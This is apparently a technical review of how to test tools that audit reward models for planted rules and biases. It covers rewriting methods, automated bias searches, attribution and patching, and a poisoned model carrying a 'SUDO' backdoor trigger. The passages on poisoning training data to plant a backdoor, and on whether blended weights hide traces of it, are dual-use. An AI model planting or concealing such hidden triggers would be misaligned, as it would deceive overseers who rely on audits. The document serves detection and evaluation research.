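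The team compared each model with its own retrained version because comparing different models would have been misleading. Among the original models, almost every tool did better on the more capable ones. But an investigator that saw ten of a model's decisions and no tool output also did better on those models, and a model's chat quality can't have affected that result. Both patterns arose because simple rules are easier to work out and also do less damage when a model learns them.

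Results from other models are mixed. In 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, general knowledge correlated with the logit lens's success when the lens read the planted model alone (0.76). Most of this correlation reflected the choice of training method, because preference training did better on both measures. Among the medical models, the Jacobian lens found more of the racial bias in models that were more accurate (0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Damage can therefore change a tool's result in either direction, and the safest response is to prevent the damage.

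Wang and colleagues recommend preference training and then blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Blended models had the best combined scores on the other measures for all three medical biases. In one model with an age bias, blending raised medical accuracy from 82% of the original model's to as much as 97%. The bias stayed about as strong when the blend kept 80% of the weight change, but became too weak at 60% or less.

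The same approach could produce more natural reward models, but it may not hide how they learned the rule. Blending shrinks every weight change by the same proportion, so a trace in the activations could become fainter and still reveal the rule.

### A simple baseline: compare the scores

The evidence on traces suggests a simple check for reward models, although this is an inference and not an established test. Before trying a complex tool, researchers can rank a long list of attributes by how much the planted model's scores for them differ from a comparison model's. A clean model is the best comparison, but the reward model from before fine-tuning will do if no clean model exists.

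1. Score about 1,000 ordinary answers with both models.
2. Fit the line *planted score = α + γ × base score*, and record how far each answer lies above or below it.
3. For each attribute, subtract the average distance for answers without it from the average for answers with it.
4. Divide each result by its standard error and rank the attributes by size.

The line in step 2 matters because training may stretch all the scores. If answers with an attribute already scored three points higher than answers without it, a 20% stretch makes the attribute appear to gain 0.6 points, even though it has nothing to do with the rule.

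The comparison can be very sensitive. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers open with "Sure", scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 3, and the distances from the line vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. A bonus of 1.1 is then about 15 times its standard error, compared with 2.5 times if we use only the planted model's scores. A bonus of 0.2 is only 2.8 times its standard error. In a list of 200 unrelated attributes, about one would reach that ratio by chance, so the weak rule might not rank first.

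If the ranking puts "Sure" at the top, a complex tool's success on the same model is weak evidence for the tool, because anyone with both models could have found the rule from this simple ranking. The ranking serves the same purpose as sorting variables by variance in causal discovery.

A complex tool can still improve on the ranking. The ranking can't find an attribute that isn't on the list, and it may put "polite tone" next to "Sure" without showing which one the model rewards. Because it averages over prompts, it will also miss a rule whose effects on different prompts cancel out. It also requires a base model, which users of an ordinary reward model usually don't have, so a tool that finds the rule from the planted model alone is more useful, even if the ranking finds it too.

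## Testing tools that see only a reward model's inputs and scores

Black-box tools work even when a reward model's owner keeps the weights private. Tools that measure the effect of a named attribute are easier to test than tools that search for unnamed attributes, because a search can fail at several points.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues define an attribute's effect as the average change in score when a response gains the attribute and nothing else about it changes:

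average effect = average of (score with the attribute − score without it)

A dataset normally contains only one version of each response, so the RATE method uses a language model to write the other. The simplest estimate compares each original with its rewrite, but the rewriter usually changes other things as well.

Suppose an attribute has no effect on the score, and 80% of the originals have it. Suppose also that every original contains typos, every rewrite fixes them, and clean spelling raises the score by 0.5 points.

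| Originals | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| With the attribute (80%) | original − rewrite = −0.5 | second rewrite − first rewrite = 0 |
| Without the attribute (20%) | rewrite − original = +0.5 | first rewrite − second rewrite = 0 |
| Weighted average | −0.3 | 0 |

When each original is compared with a single rewrite, the attribute appears to lower the score by 0.3 points, because most of the versions that have it are originals with typos. RATE rewrites each rewrite to restore the original's attribute value, then compares the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so their scores are equal.

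The average error from a single rewrite depends on how many of the originals have the attribute. If half did, the errors of −0.5 and +0.5 would cancel and the average would be right, but the estimate for each group would still be off by half a point. The group estimates matter because the true effect can also differ between groups. For example, making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the score more than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it.

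The second rewrite adds little expense. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### When the errors don't cancel

Reber and colleagues proved that RATE gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold:

1. **The side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** Adding the attribute and removing it must leave the same mix of other changes, such as corrected typos.
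2. **The side effects simply add to the score.** Clean spelling must be worth the same amount whether or not the response has the attribute.

The score then has two parts. One depends on the attribute and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and the other depends on what the rewriter may change. The second part has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels out when RATE subtracts one average score from the other. Reber and colleagues present the proof only as evidence that imperfect rewrites can work, and the method may also work when the assumptions don't hold exactly.

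Their published samples show how the first assumption could fail. When asked to make two chat answers more positive, GPT-4o opened both with "Certainly!". One of the original answers was a request for clarification, and its score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite made the answer negative again but kept "Certainly!", and the score fell only to 0.094. The estimated effect of sentiment is therefore 0.031 when the first rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.014 when it is compared with the second rewrite.

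The second rewrite helped here because the original counted as negative. With positive originals, it can do harm. Take a planted model that adds 1.1 for "Sure" and ignores sentiment. Suppose the rewriter opens every positive rewrite with "Sure" and leaves the opening alone when it makes an answer negative. If 80% of the originals are positive and none opens with "Sure", the estimated effects of sentiment are

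one rewrite: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22

two rewrites: 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.88

The correct answer is 0, so the second rewrite makes the error four times as large.

The second assumption fails when the attribute's effect depends on something the rewriter changes. Suppose the bonus for "Sure" applies only to answers without a bulleted list, and the rewriter turns most prose into lists. Both rewrites will usually contain a list, so RATE's estimate will be near zero even if the bonus applies to every original. A bonus that depends on the prompt doesn't cause this problem, because the rewriter doesn't change the prompt, but RATE would still estimate only the average effect across prompts.

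Some attributes also make no sense for some texts. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes in a negative tone, the new version asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases, and used only datasets in which the attribute was consistently meaningful.

### Tests with known or controlled effects

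In their first test, Reber and colleagues measured how much starting a film review with a vowel changes its score from the reward model FsfairX. The true effect should be close to zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. The second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original review with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.

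As the number of misspelled words increased, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative. The naive estimate, which just compares the average scores of reviews with and without the attribute, also became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

The second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be close to zero. Reber and colleagues changed the mix of reviews in steps until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate rose as length and sentiment became more correlated. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's barely changed.

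For the third test, they measured how helpfulness affects the scores of ArmoRM, another reward model. They expected a positive effect but didn't know its size. They made helpful answers in the test data increasingly likely to also be complex, which shouldn't change the effect of helpfulness. The naive estimate grew, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and RATE's changed less than the other's.

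These tests are good evidence that RATE resists misleading correlations in the data, but weaker evidence that it measures the size of an effect correctly. The true effect was about zero in two tests and unknown in the third, so a tool that always reported half the true effect would pass all three.

A planted bonus could fill this gap. The evaluator could run RATE once, then score the same texts again with a bonus b for the attribute. Everything else cancels, so the estimate should rise by

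b × (share of "with" versions that have the attribute − share of "without" versions that have it)

If b is 1.1 and the shares are 95% and 5%, the estimate rises by 0.99. The 0.11 shortfall from b reflects how often the rewriter failed to add or remove the attribute. To test whether side effects cancel, the evaluator could instead put the bonus on something the rewriter tends to change, such as "Certainly!", and check whether the estimated effect of sentiment stays the same.

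On ordinary reward models, Reber and colleagues found that the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, while those for sentiment were smaller. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" of reward models may come from the way researchers measured it. This is plausible given the tests, but nobody knows the true effect of length in these models.

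### Searching for attributes without a list

RATE can only measure an attribute that somebody has already thought of. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* describes a search for attributes that a reward model favors but a language model acting as judge disfavors. Wang and colleagues ran the search separately on 20 topics, from Python debugging to the meaning of dreams.

1. Six language models of different sizes answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
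2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The search starts with 64 proposals.
3. A rewriter adds each attribute to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. The average rise in score measures how much the reward model likes the attribute, and the judge chooses between the same pairs of answers.
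4. The search keeps 16 attributes that combine a large rise in score with a low opinion from the judge. A language model proposes four variations of each, and the search tests these too. After five rounds, it has tried 320 attributes and keeps up to ten.
5. Three different rewriters test the survivors on new prompts.

Testing on new prompts matters because the best of hundreds of candidate attributes scores well partly by chance. The published intervals imply that the change in score varies between answers with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the search tried 320 attributes that had no effect, using 32 answers for each, the best would appear to add about 1.2 points, which is as large as some of the effects Wang and colleagues later confirmed.

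The search compares each original with a single rewrite and doesn't use RATE's correction. The originals usually lack the attribute, so nearly every rewrite adds it, and the side effects of rewriting can't cancel. In the typo example, an attribute with no effect on the score would appear to add the full 0.5 points.

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the rewriters to leave mistakes alone. Another language model graded how well each edit changed only the attribute, and most edits scored 9 or 10 out of 10. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, warns that a rewrite can pass such checks and still contain unintended changes, and recommends keeping those changes small relative to the intended effect.

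Wang and colleagues also required at least two of the three rewriters to agree. For answers to requests for TikTok ideas, the search produced the hypothesis that the reward model gives higher scores to long bullet points. One rewriter's edits raised the score by 6.4 points, but the others' raised it by only 0.3 and 1.0, so the hypothesis failed. Requiring agreement doesn't protect against unintended changes that all the rewriters make, such as lengthening an answer by adding a sentence.

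### The injected-bias test

Wang and colleagues tested part of the search on rules they had planted. They chose three attributes that a program can find by matching text: an affirmative opening such as "Sure", section headings, and bulleted or numbered lists. They took an ordinary reward model and added a bonus b to the score of any response with the chosen attribute. They also added Gaussian noise, with its size set by a, to represent the effects of everything else.

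Wang and colleagues used the same reward model as the judge, but subtracted b instead of adding it, because the search assumes that the judge and the reward model disagree about the attribute. They then measured recall, which here means how often the language model in step 2 proposed the planted attribute. They ran each condition ten times.

For affirmative openings, they kept the bonus b fixed and varied the noise. The language model could still propose the right attribute when the bonus was very small relative to the noise, but such a weak bonus leaves little evidence in the scores. If the standard deviation of the noise is five times the bonus, an answer that opens with "Sure" outscores an otherwise equal answer only 56% of the time, a difference that would rarely be visible in a short ranked list.

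Wang and colleagues infer that the language model proposes some attributes that don't separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones, probably because those attributes stand out in the text. This is useful in a search that tests every proposal afterwards, but it makes recall a poor measure of whether the language model used the scores. Running the test with the bonus b set to zero would show how often the model proposes the planted attribute anyway. If it proposed "affirmative opening" in six of ten runs without a bonus, proposing it in seven of ten with one would be little evidence that it used the scores.

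Recall also depended on how common the attribute was. Across combinations of attributes and topics in which anywhere from few to nearly all responses had the attribute, recall was highest when many had it and many lacked it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the language model sees eight answers and a share f of all answers has the attribute. The chance that it sees at least one answer with the attribute and one without is

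1 − f⁸ − (1 − f)⁸

This is 99% when half of all answers have the attribute, but only 15% when 2% or 98% of them do. The exact shape of the relationship in the experiment is uncertain, because eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from 49% to 94%.

The test covers only the proposal step. It doesn't show whether the rewriters would have measured b correctly, whether the attribute would have survived the later rounds, or whether the final validation would have confirmed it. The bonus was also outside the network, so it was more uniform than most learned preferences. All three rules are also easy to see and name.

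To test the whole search, an evaluator would have to change the judge's role. The search discards attributes the judge prefers, so it might drop a planted bonus for admitting uncertainty even after measuring it perfectly. One solution is to replace the judge with the clean model and keep the attributes whose effects differ most between it and the model with the planted bonus. Wang and colleagues note that their setup can compare any two models in this way.

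### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

On the real reward model Skywork-V2-8B, the search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. Ten passed the final validation, which required the reward model to favour the attribute and the judge to disfavour it.

This figure understates how well the search described the reward model. Three other candidates reliably raised the score but failed because the judge didn't clearly dislike them. One was a sentence explaining what would change the assistant's view, which raised scores by 1.7 to 3.1 points on political questions. Counting these three, 13 of the 17 candidates correctly described something the reward model favours.

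However, the validation used the same kind of edit as the search, so it could have missed a side effect common to all three rewriters. One confirmed attribute was a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic was distressing, which raised scores by 2.5 to 3.2 points on questions about conspiracy theories. In one example, the original answer was just "I can't help with that." The reward model may give higher scores for the suggestion itself, or for any less abrupt refusal. Adding a different sentence of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

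There is no known list of Skywork-V2-8B's biases to check the results against, but Wang and colleagues say the injected-bias test makes it unlikely that the search missed any obvious and pervasive ones. That is reasonable for attributes as visible as lists, if the later steps work as intended. The test provides little evidence about preferences like the one for three spaces between words, which they found most surprising.

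The search reached this attribute indirectly. One sampled answer to a political question contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as an attribute, which lowered the score by 0.40. The search then tried repeated words, which lowered the score by 0.76, and extra spacing between words, which raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces. The proposal step would probably not have found this attribute by itself. Wang and colleagues also compared five rounds of search with three rounds and with one, trying 320 attributes each time. Five rounds seemed to work best, but the researchers ran each version only once.

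The preference for triple spaces also reverses between topics. Triple spaces raised scores by 2.4 points on questions about conspiracy theories and lowered them by 3.7 on requests for workplace emails. The effect was positive on 13 topics and negative on seven, so its average across all 20 was only about 0.07. The injected-bias test used no rule whose effect reverses between topics.

### Training a model to write explanations

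RewardExplainer, a tool by He and colleagues, explains why one response scored higher than another. It learns from edits during training. GPT-4o first wrote example explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller language model learned to imitate them. The smaller model then proposed several explanations for each of 4,000 more pairs.

An editor added each proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passed if both scores moved in the expected direction. Further training taught the model to prefer passing explanations over failing ones.

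For FsfairX, 32% of the explanations from one version of the tool passed both tests before the further training on this feedback, and 48% passed afterwards. GPT-4o's explanations passed 36% of the time without any training for the task, and those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed 21% of the time.

Testing both adding and removing an attribute partly makes up for the lack of a second rewrite. Suppose every edit also fixes typos, which adds 0.5 points. An attribute that doesn't affect the score then passes the first test, because the edit that adds it raises the score by 0.5, but fails the second, because the edit that removes it also raises the score by 0.5. However, weak preferences fail the second test too. If the attribute is worth 0.3 points, the edit that removes it changes the score by −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so a correct explanation counts as wrong.

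Side effects are more dangerous when they change direction with the edit. If adding a behaviour lengthens a response and removing it shortens the response, a reward model that scores only length will appear to respond to almost any behaviour.

An edit can also change how correct a response is. One published example tests whether the reward model scores responses higher when they answer directly before giving further context. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response confusingly mentions cattle having wings before denying that they can fly. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose by 2.7 points. The direct opening, the clearer correction or both may have raised the score.

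He and colleagues also made random edits, but they graded these only for quality and didn't report how often they passed the two tests, so it is unclear how much of the 48% the tool would get by chance. They used a different language model as the editor in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the tool had only learned one editor's habits. But they still measured the same kind of success that the tool was trained to achieve.

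The tool scores higher, up to 92%, on predicting the original preference, but this is weaker evidence because the tool is given the winning response before it writes the explanation.

As a practical test, He and colleagues used the tool's explanations to look for biases and then retrained the reward models to resist them. On a benchmark of misleading responses, FsfairX's score rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 74.8%, so more than half of the improvement didn't require the explanations. The remaining improvement suggests that the explanations were useful, but not that each one correctly described what the model rewarded.

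None of these tests uses a planted rule. When He and colleagues write about "injecting" biases, they mean adding a suspected bias to the losing responses in the retraining data. Planting a bonus of b for "Sure" would at least show how often the editor causes a correct explanation to fail. If the word doesn't affect the original reward model's score, a clean edit should raise the score by b when it adds "Sure" and lower it by b when it removes the word. Any other change in score would come from the editor.

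## Testing tools that read a reward model's internal activations

A black-box tool can measure how much an opening word adds to a response's score, but it can't show which parts of the network produce the increase. White-box tools are meant to show this, and they might also point to a preference that nobody thought to test. So far, most tests of these tools on reward models have either started from an attribute the researchers already knew about or had no known answer to check the results against.

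### How the score splits into contributions

Inside a reward model, each token has its own internal state. Every layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the state, so after L layers the state at the final token is a sum:

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the token's starting representation, the a terms are attention outputs and the m terms are MLP outputs. The score is w·h + b, and multiplying the whole sum by w is the same as multiplying each part and adding up the results:

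score = w·e + w·a₁ + w·m₁ + … + w·a_L + w·m_L + b

Each term is one component's contribution, in points. A model with 32 layers has 64 components, plus the starting representation. Nadaf built the reward-lens library around this equation.

The equation needs a correction because most models divide the final state by its size before scoring it. Suppose three components contribute 30, 10 and −20 before this division, and the size is 10. Their final contributions are 3, 1 and −2, so the score is 2. If removing the second component also reduces the size to 8, the score becomes (30 − 20)/8 = 1.25. Removing the component therefore lowers the score by 0.75, even though it contributed 1.

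The library's lens computes a provisional score by adding up the contributions up to a chosen layer. For each pair of responses, Nadaf recorded the point in the network where the gap between the two provisional scores first reached half its final size. On average, this point was 90 to 93% of the way through Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the type of pair, and 64 to 78% of the way through ArmoRM.

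Attribution lists the contributions one by one. The last MLP's contribution was among the ten largest in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. This doesn't independently confirm the lens result, because the change in the lens from one layer to the next is exactly the sum of that layer's contributions. A late rise in the lens also doesn't prove that the model detects the attribute late. An early layer may record "Sure" in a direction perpendicular to w, which the lens can't measure, and a late layer may then convert it into points.

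For activation patching, the library copies one component's output from the rejected response into the preferred one. The resulting change in score includes any effect the patch has through later components.

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to divide the score. If an autoencoder represents the final state as features with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and directions d₁, d₂ and so on, then

contribution of feature i = fᵢ × (w·dᵢ)

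A feature for agreeable openings with a strength of 2.2 and a w·d of 0.5 would contribute 1.1 points to the score. The contributions only approximately add up to the score, because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the state perfectly. If the autoencoder reads an earlier layer, the formula also leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature. Nadaf's library can calculate this measure, but the paper lists the experiment as future work.

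### Attribution did not predict patching

Nadaf ran the lens and attribution on about 695 response pairs for each model. Patching is much slower, since testing all 64 components on one pair takes about half an hour on a high-end GPU. At that rate, 695 pairs would take about two weeks. The comparison between attribution and patching therefore uses only three pairs per model, one of each type.

For each pair, Nadaf ranked the components once by the size of their attribution and once by the size of their patching effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means they are reversed.

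| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution clearly predicted the patching results poorly on these six pairs, but three pairs per model are too few for a reliable average.

In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points. Patching had the largest effect at the first MLP, at 30.3 points, followed by the second, at 11.5. The first MLP's effect was almost five times the average gap of 6.4 points between the two responses in a helpfulness pair. This suggests that the patch scrambled the text for every later layer rather than removing the reason for the preference.

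Nadaf didn't plant a rule in either model, so the experiment shows that the two tools disagree but can't show which one more accurately identifies what a model rewards.

### A small network in which the tools disagree

Two accurate tools can disagree because they measure different things. Take a network with four components:

- A adds 2 to the score.
- B reads A's output and adds its exact opposite, −2.
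- C adds nothing to the score but sends a signal to D.
- D adds 2 when it receives C's signal, and nothing otherwise.

The score is 2 − 2 + 0 + 2 = 2. If we remove A, B has nothing to cancel and also drops to zero, so the score stays at 2. If we remove C, D stops adding its 2 points and the score falls to zero.

| Component | Attribution | Fall in score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | −2 | −2 (the score rises) |
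| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

Every number is correct, but the rank correlation between the sizes in the two columns is −0.33. A negative correlation like the one on Skywork therefore doesn't prove that either tool is faulty.

Suppose the planted rule is a bonus of 2 for opening with "Sure". Component C detects the word and D adds the bonus, while A and B respond to something else in the text. Attribution misses C and wrongly includes A and B. Removing components one at a time finds C and D, but it also picks out B, which matters only because it cancels A.

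Comparing the response with an otherwise identical one without "Sure" works better. A and B have the same outputs in both versions, so their attributions don't change and patching them has no effect. Only D's attribution changes, while patching either C or D has an effect. A planted rule makes such pairs easy to write, whereas the two responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways.

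### Results that redundancy can't explain

Nadaf attributes the small patching effects of late MLPs to redundancy, meaning that other components compensate for the change. Redundancy can't fully explain the small effect of the last MLP, because no component comes after it to compensate. Replacing its output at the final token should change the score by the difference between its contributions to the two responses' scores, apart from the rescaling.

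The cause may be how the library copies activations. It matches the two texts position by position from the start and stops when the shorter one ends. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its original activations. The last MLP affects the score only through that token, so patching this MLP would not change the score, however much the MLP contributes to it.

This also matters for the "Sure" test, because adding the word shifts every later word and the library would match each one with a different word. An evaluator can avoid this by replacing "Sure" with another opening of the same token length. Before using a patching tool on a planted rule, it is also worth checking that patching the last component at the final token gives the result the equation predicts.

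Two other measures in the library agree almost too closely. Nadaf estimated directions for six concepts, including confidence, hedging and agreement, by comparing activations for contrasting texts. Their alignment with w ranged from 0.245 to 0.340 on Skywork. Nadaf also added each direction to the internal state in varying amounts and measured how quickly the score rose. The ratio of this slope to the alignment was between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts.

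Adding αv to the final state changes the score by α(w·v) before rescaling, so the score change is guaranteed to be nearly proportional to α. In that case, the straight lines in the results follow mostly from the formula and provide little extra evidence that the model uses the concept.

The library's tools gave conflicting results on whether confidence raises or lowers the score. Adding the confidence direction raised Skywork's score, but when Nadaf compared hedged texts with confident ones, the confident versions scored lower. That comparison used only two pairs, so it may be wrong. Nadaf would have known the correct sign if the model had been given a planted bonus for confidence.

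### ArmoRM and its labelled heads

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 scoring heads, each of which predicts one kind of rating, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. A separate gating network weights the heads according to the prompt, so ArmoRM has no single scoring direction.

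Most of the heads gave higher scores to more verbose answers. To reduce this bias, the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head:

score = Σ gᵢ × (rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity)

Here rᵢ is the score from head i, gᵢ is its weight for this prompt, and λᵢ sets the size of the correction. Each head is linear, so for any one prompt the heads combine into a single direction:

w(prompt) = Σ gᵢ × (wᵢ − λᵢ × w_verbosity)

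The gating network doesn't take the response as input, so this direction is the same for both responses in a pair, and exact attribution is possible one prompt at a time. Nadaf instead used the plain average of the 19 directions, which gives verbosity a weight of about +0.05, compared with −0.11 in the worked example in ArmoRM's documentation. The ArmoRM correlations above therefore describe an average that the model doesn't use to score responses.

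ArmoRM is built on an existing reward model, FsfairX, and keeps everything below the scoring heads unchanged, so the two models should have the same internal states when given the same text. Yet in tests by Zhang and colleagues, FsfairX tended to score affirmative wording higher, while ArmoRM usually scored it lower. A probe for affirmative wording would give the same result on both models, so a tool has to take the scoring layer into account to show which wording a model scores higher.

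The names of ArmoRM's heads describe what the developers trained each head to predict. A head may have learned something else, so the names are not a reliable answer key. If helpful answers in the training data were usually longer, a head that measured only length could predict helpfulness ratings fairly well.

ArmoRM's model card, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, gives one example. For a list of synonyms for "beautiful", the heads' predictions of five ratings were all within about 0.7 points of the actual ratings. This is encouraging, but heads that rely on related qualities could produce the same result.

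An audit of the heads needs pairs of responses that differ in one rating and match in the others. On pairs that differ only in helpfulness, the helpfulness head should predict the better response more often than the other heads do. Ordinary preference data is a poor test of the heads' labels, because people choose responses for many reasons. A head that measured verbosity perfectly could still predict their choices no better than chance.

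Even a correct label doesn't explain how the model uses a head. In the synonym example, the head with the largest weight was "code-complexity", although the prompt had nothing to do with code. The developers trained the gating network to predict preferences, so it can use any head that helps, whatever its label.

### Detecting a planted backdoor

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closest to testing a white-box tool on a planted rule. One of the four reward models it covers has the "SUDO" backdoor described earlier, which was planted by poisoning 10% of the model's training examples. The trigger reversed 92.5% of the preferences the model had got right on one dataset and 96.9% on another.

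The researchers also reversed preferences in all four models by having GPT-4o paraphrase the responses, or by adding a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. For each kind of change, they trained a small classifier to distinguish the reversed pairs from the original ones. One version used the sparse autoencoder features of the two responses, and another used the raw activations. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on a harmlessness dataset.

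| Reward model | Paraphrases, raw | Paraphrases, sparse | Added phrases, raw | Added phrases, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 50.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 94.9% | 77.5% | 94.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 54.1% | 92.1% | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 51.4% | 92.7% | 73.6% | 98.2% |

For the backdoor, accuracy was 54.3% with raw activations and 92.7% with sparse features. On a dataset about truthfulness, the figures were 88.7% and 99.3%.

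The sparse features clearly helped, but the comparison may exaggerate their benefit. Given a compressed version of the raw activations, the classifier was only 34.5% accurate on the backdoor, well below the 50% expected from guessing if both groups were equally large. The random split between training and test data may have caused this. If the original version of a pair was in the training data and the "SUDO" version was in the test data, a classifier that recognised the pair would give the wrong answer.

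The classifier also became less accurate on new versions of the same changes. On Skywork-Llama, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% for added phrases with new wording, and from 94.6% to 72.5% for paraphrases written by Claude.

The classifier needs examples of the trigger, so it can't discover a rule that nobody knows about. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves detection without prior knowledge of the trigger to future work. Even when the classifier detects the trigger, it might be responding to the presence of an unusual word, whether or not the word affects the score.

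The same study has stronger evidence that suppressing sparse features can change a rule's effect. The poisoned model had ranked all the "SUDO" pairs incorrectly. The researchers then suppressed the 200 features whose activations rose most on altered examples. With those features suppressed, the model ranked 95.1% of the "SUDO" pairs correctly and still ranked 95.6% of the original pairs correctly. Suppressing 200 random features corrected only 14.1% of the "SUDO" pairs.

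For paraphrases, the chosen features corrected 35.4% of the pairs and random features corrected 34.8%. Without the random control, researchers could not have told that the choice of features mattered greatly for the backdoor but hardly at all for paraphrases.

The researchers also scored each word by its link to the chosen features, and the trigger, "SUDO", was among the top three. This result would be more impressive if they had chosen the features using ordinary text instead of examples that contained "SUDO".

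### Features that researchers choose in advance

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a reward model for safety, then looked for the features whose activations differed most between preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated each feature's relevance to safety, and they kept 32 with the highest rating. They used these features to find the preference pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, reversed the labels of those pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data.

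The table shows the results for the smaller of their two models after they reversed 5% of the labels.

| How they chose the labels | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By difference in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features lowered safety accuracy the most without harming chat accuracy, so they can pick out training examples that matter for safety. However, the researchers decided in advance to look for safety, so the experiment doesn't test whether the features would reveal an unsuspected preference.

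Their top feature also shows how a plausible label can leave out the direction of an effect and lead many readers to guess it wrong. GPT-4o described the feature as representing content that engages in or promotes harm, but its contrast score was +0.59, which means it was more active in the preferred, safer responses. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that explain why a request is harmful.

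Sun and colleagues' SteerRM also started from a known bias, this time towards formatted text. The 7.3-point gain reported earlier came from the hard part of the benchmark, where the wrong answer has better formatting than the correct one. On the easy part, where formatting favours the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points, as expected if a model relies less on formatting.

The bias did not disappear, but the average gap between easy and hard accuracy across the six main reward models fell from about 42 points to 29. Removing the effect of formatting entirely should close the gap, unless the easy and hard parts also differ in some other way.

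Removing sparse features reduced overall accuracy far less than subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, which lowered it from between 66.5% and 70.5% in the original models to between 47.6% and 59.5%. But the autoencoder also introduces error, because it replaces the internal state with an imperfect copy. Even in the layers where it worked best, this changed the reward by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points. A planted bonus of 1.1 is about that size, so an evaluator should also measure the bonus with the copy in place and no features removed.

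Sun and colleagues then tested sensitivity to politeness. Adding polite phrases to the rejected responses lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and their method raised it to 66.0%. Because they changed the test responses but not the model's weights, the experiment tests whether the method can reduce a known sensitivity, not whether it can find a planted one.

### The missing experiment

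None of these studies trains several rules into a reward model's weights and then tests whether investigators who don't know the rules can find them. The most similar tests use language models other than reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator tools for finding hidden behaviours, and Zhong and colleagues tested gradient attribution and other tools on planted decision trees.

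To test these tools, one person could choose four rules and train them into the same reward model, for example: a bonus of 1.1 for "Sure", a bonus of 0.2 for an exclamation mark, a penalty for lists that applies only to coding questions, and a bonus for naming a colour in the second sentence. Planting several rules would expose a tool that reports only the largest oddity, because it would find "Sure" and miss the rest. The same person would measure what the model had learned and write the answer key before anyone ran a tool.

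The investigators would receive the model and a set of ordinary responses, but no examples built around the rules. Some would have only black-box tools, and others would have the white-box tools as well. If the white-box tools raised the share of rules found from 40% to 60%, reliably detecting the improvement would take about 95 independent attempts per group. That many attempts would be a lot of work for people but feasible for AI investigators. Attempts on the same model aren't fully independent, so the experiment would also need several models with different rules.

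The answer key would list the attributes that the model rewards, but not the components that compute the reward. The evaluator wouldn't know from training whether the bonus for "Sure" comes from an early attention component, a late MLP or both. If an investigator names components or features, the evaluator could disable them and measure how much of the bonus remains and whether other rankings change. The evaluator could then compare the results with those from disabling the same number chosen at random, as was done for the backdoor. To check the components directly, an evaluator needs a network whose workings are already known, such as the four-component example or a compiled model.

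A sparse autoencoder's dictionary might also have no feature for a rare rule. In the backdoor study, however, the researchers trained their autoencoders on a standard preference dataset, and suppressing the right features still removed most of the trigger's effect. A dictionary may therefore be able to represent a rule without having been built around it. But the researchers used "SUDO" examples to identify which 200 of the 16,384 features to suppress, and the investigators in this experiment would have to find the relevant features without such examples.

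## Separating a tool's contribution from baselines and false alarms

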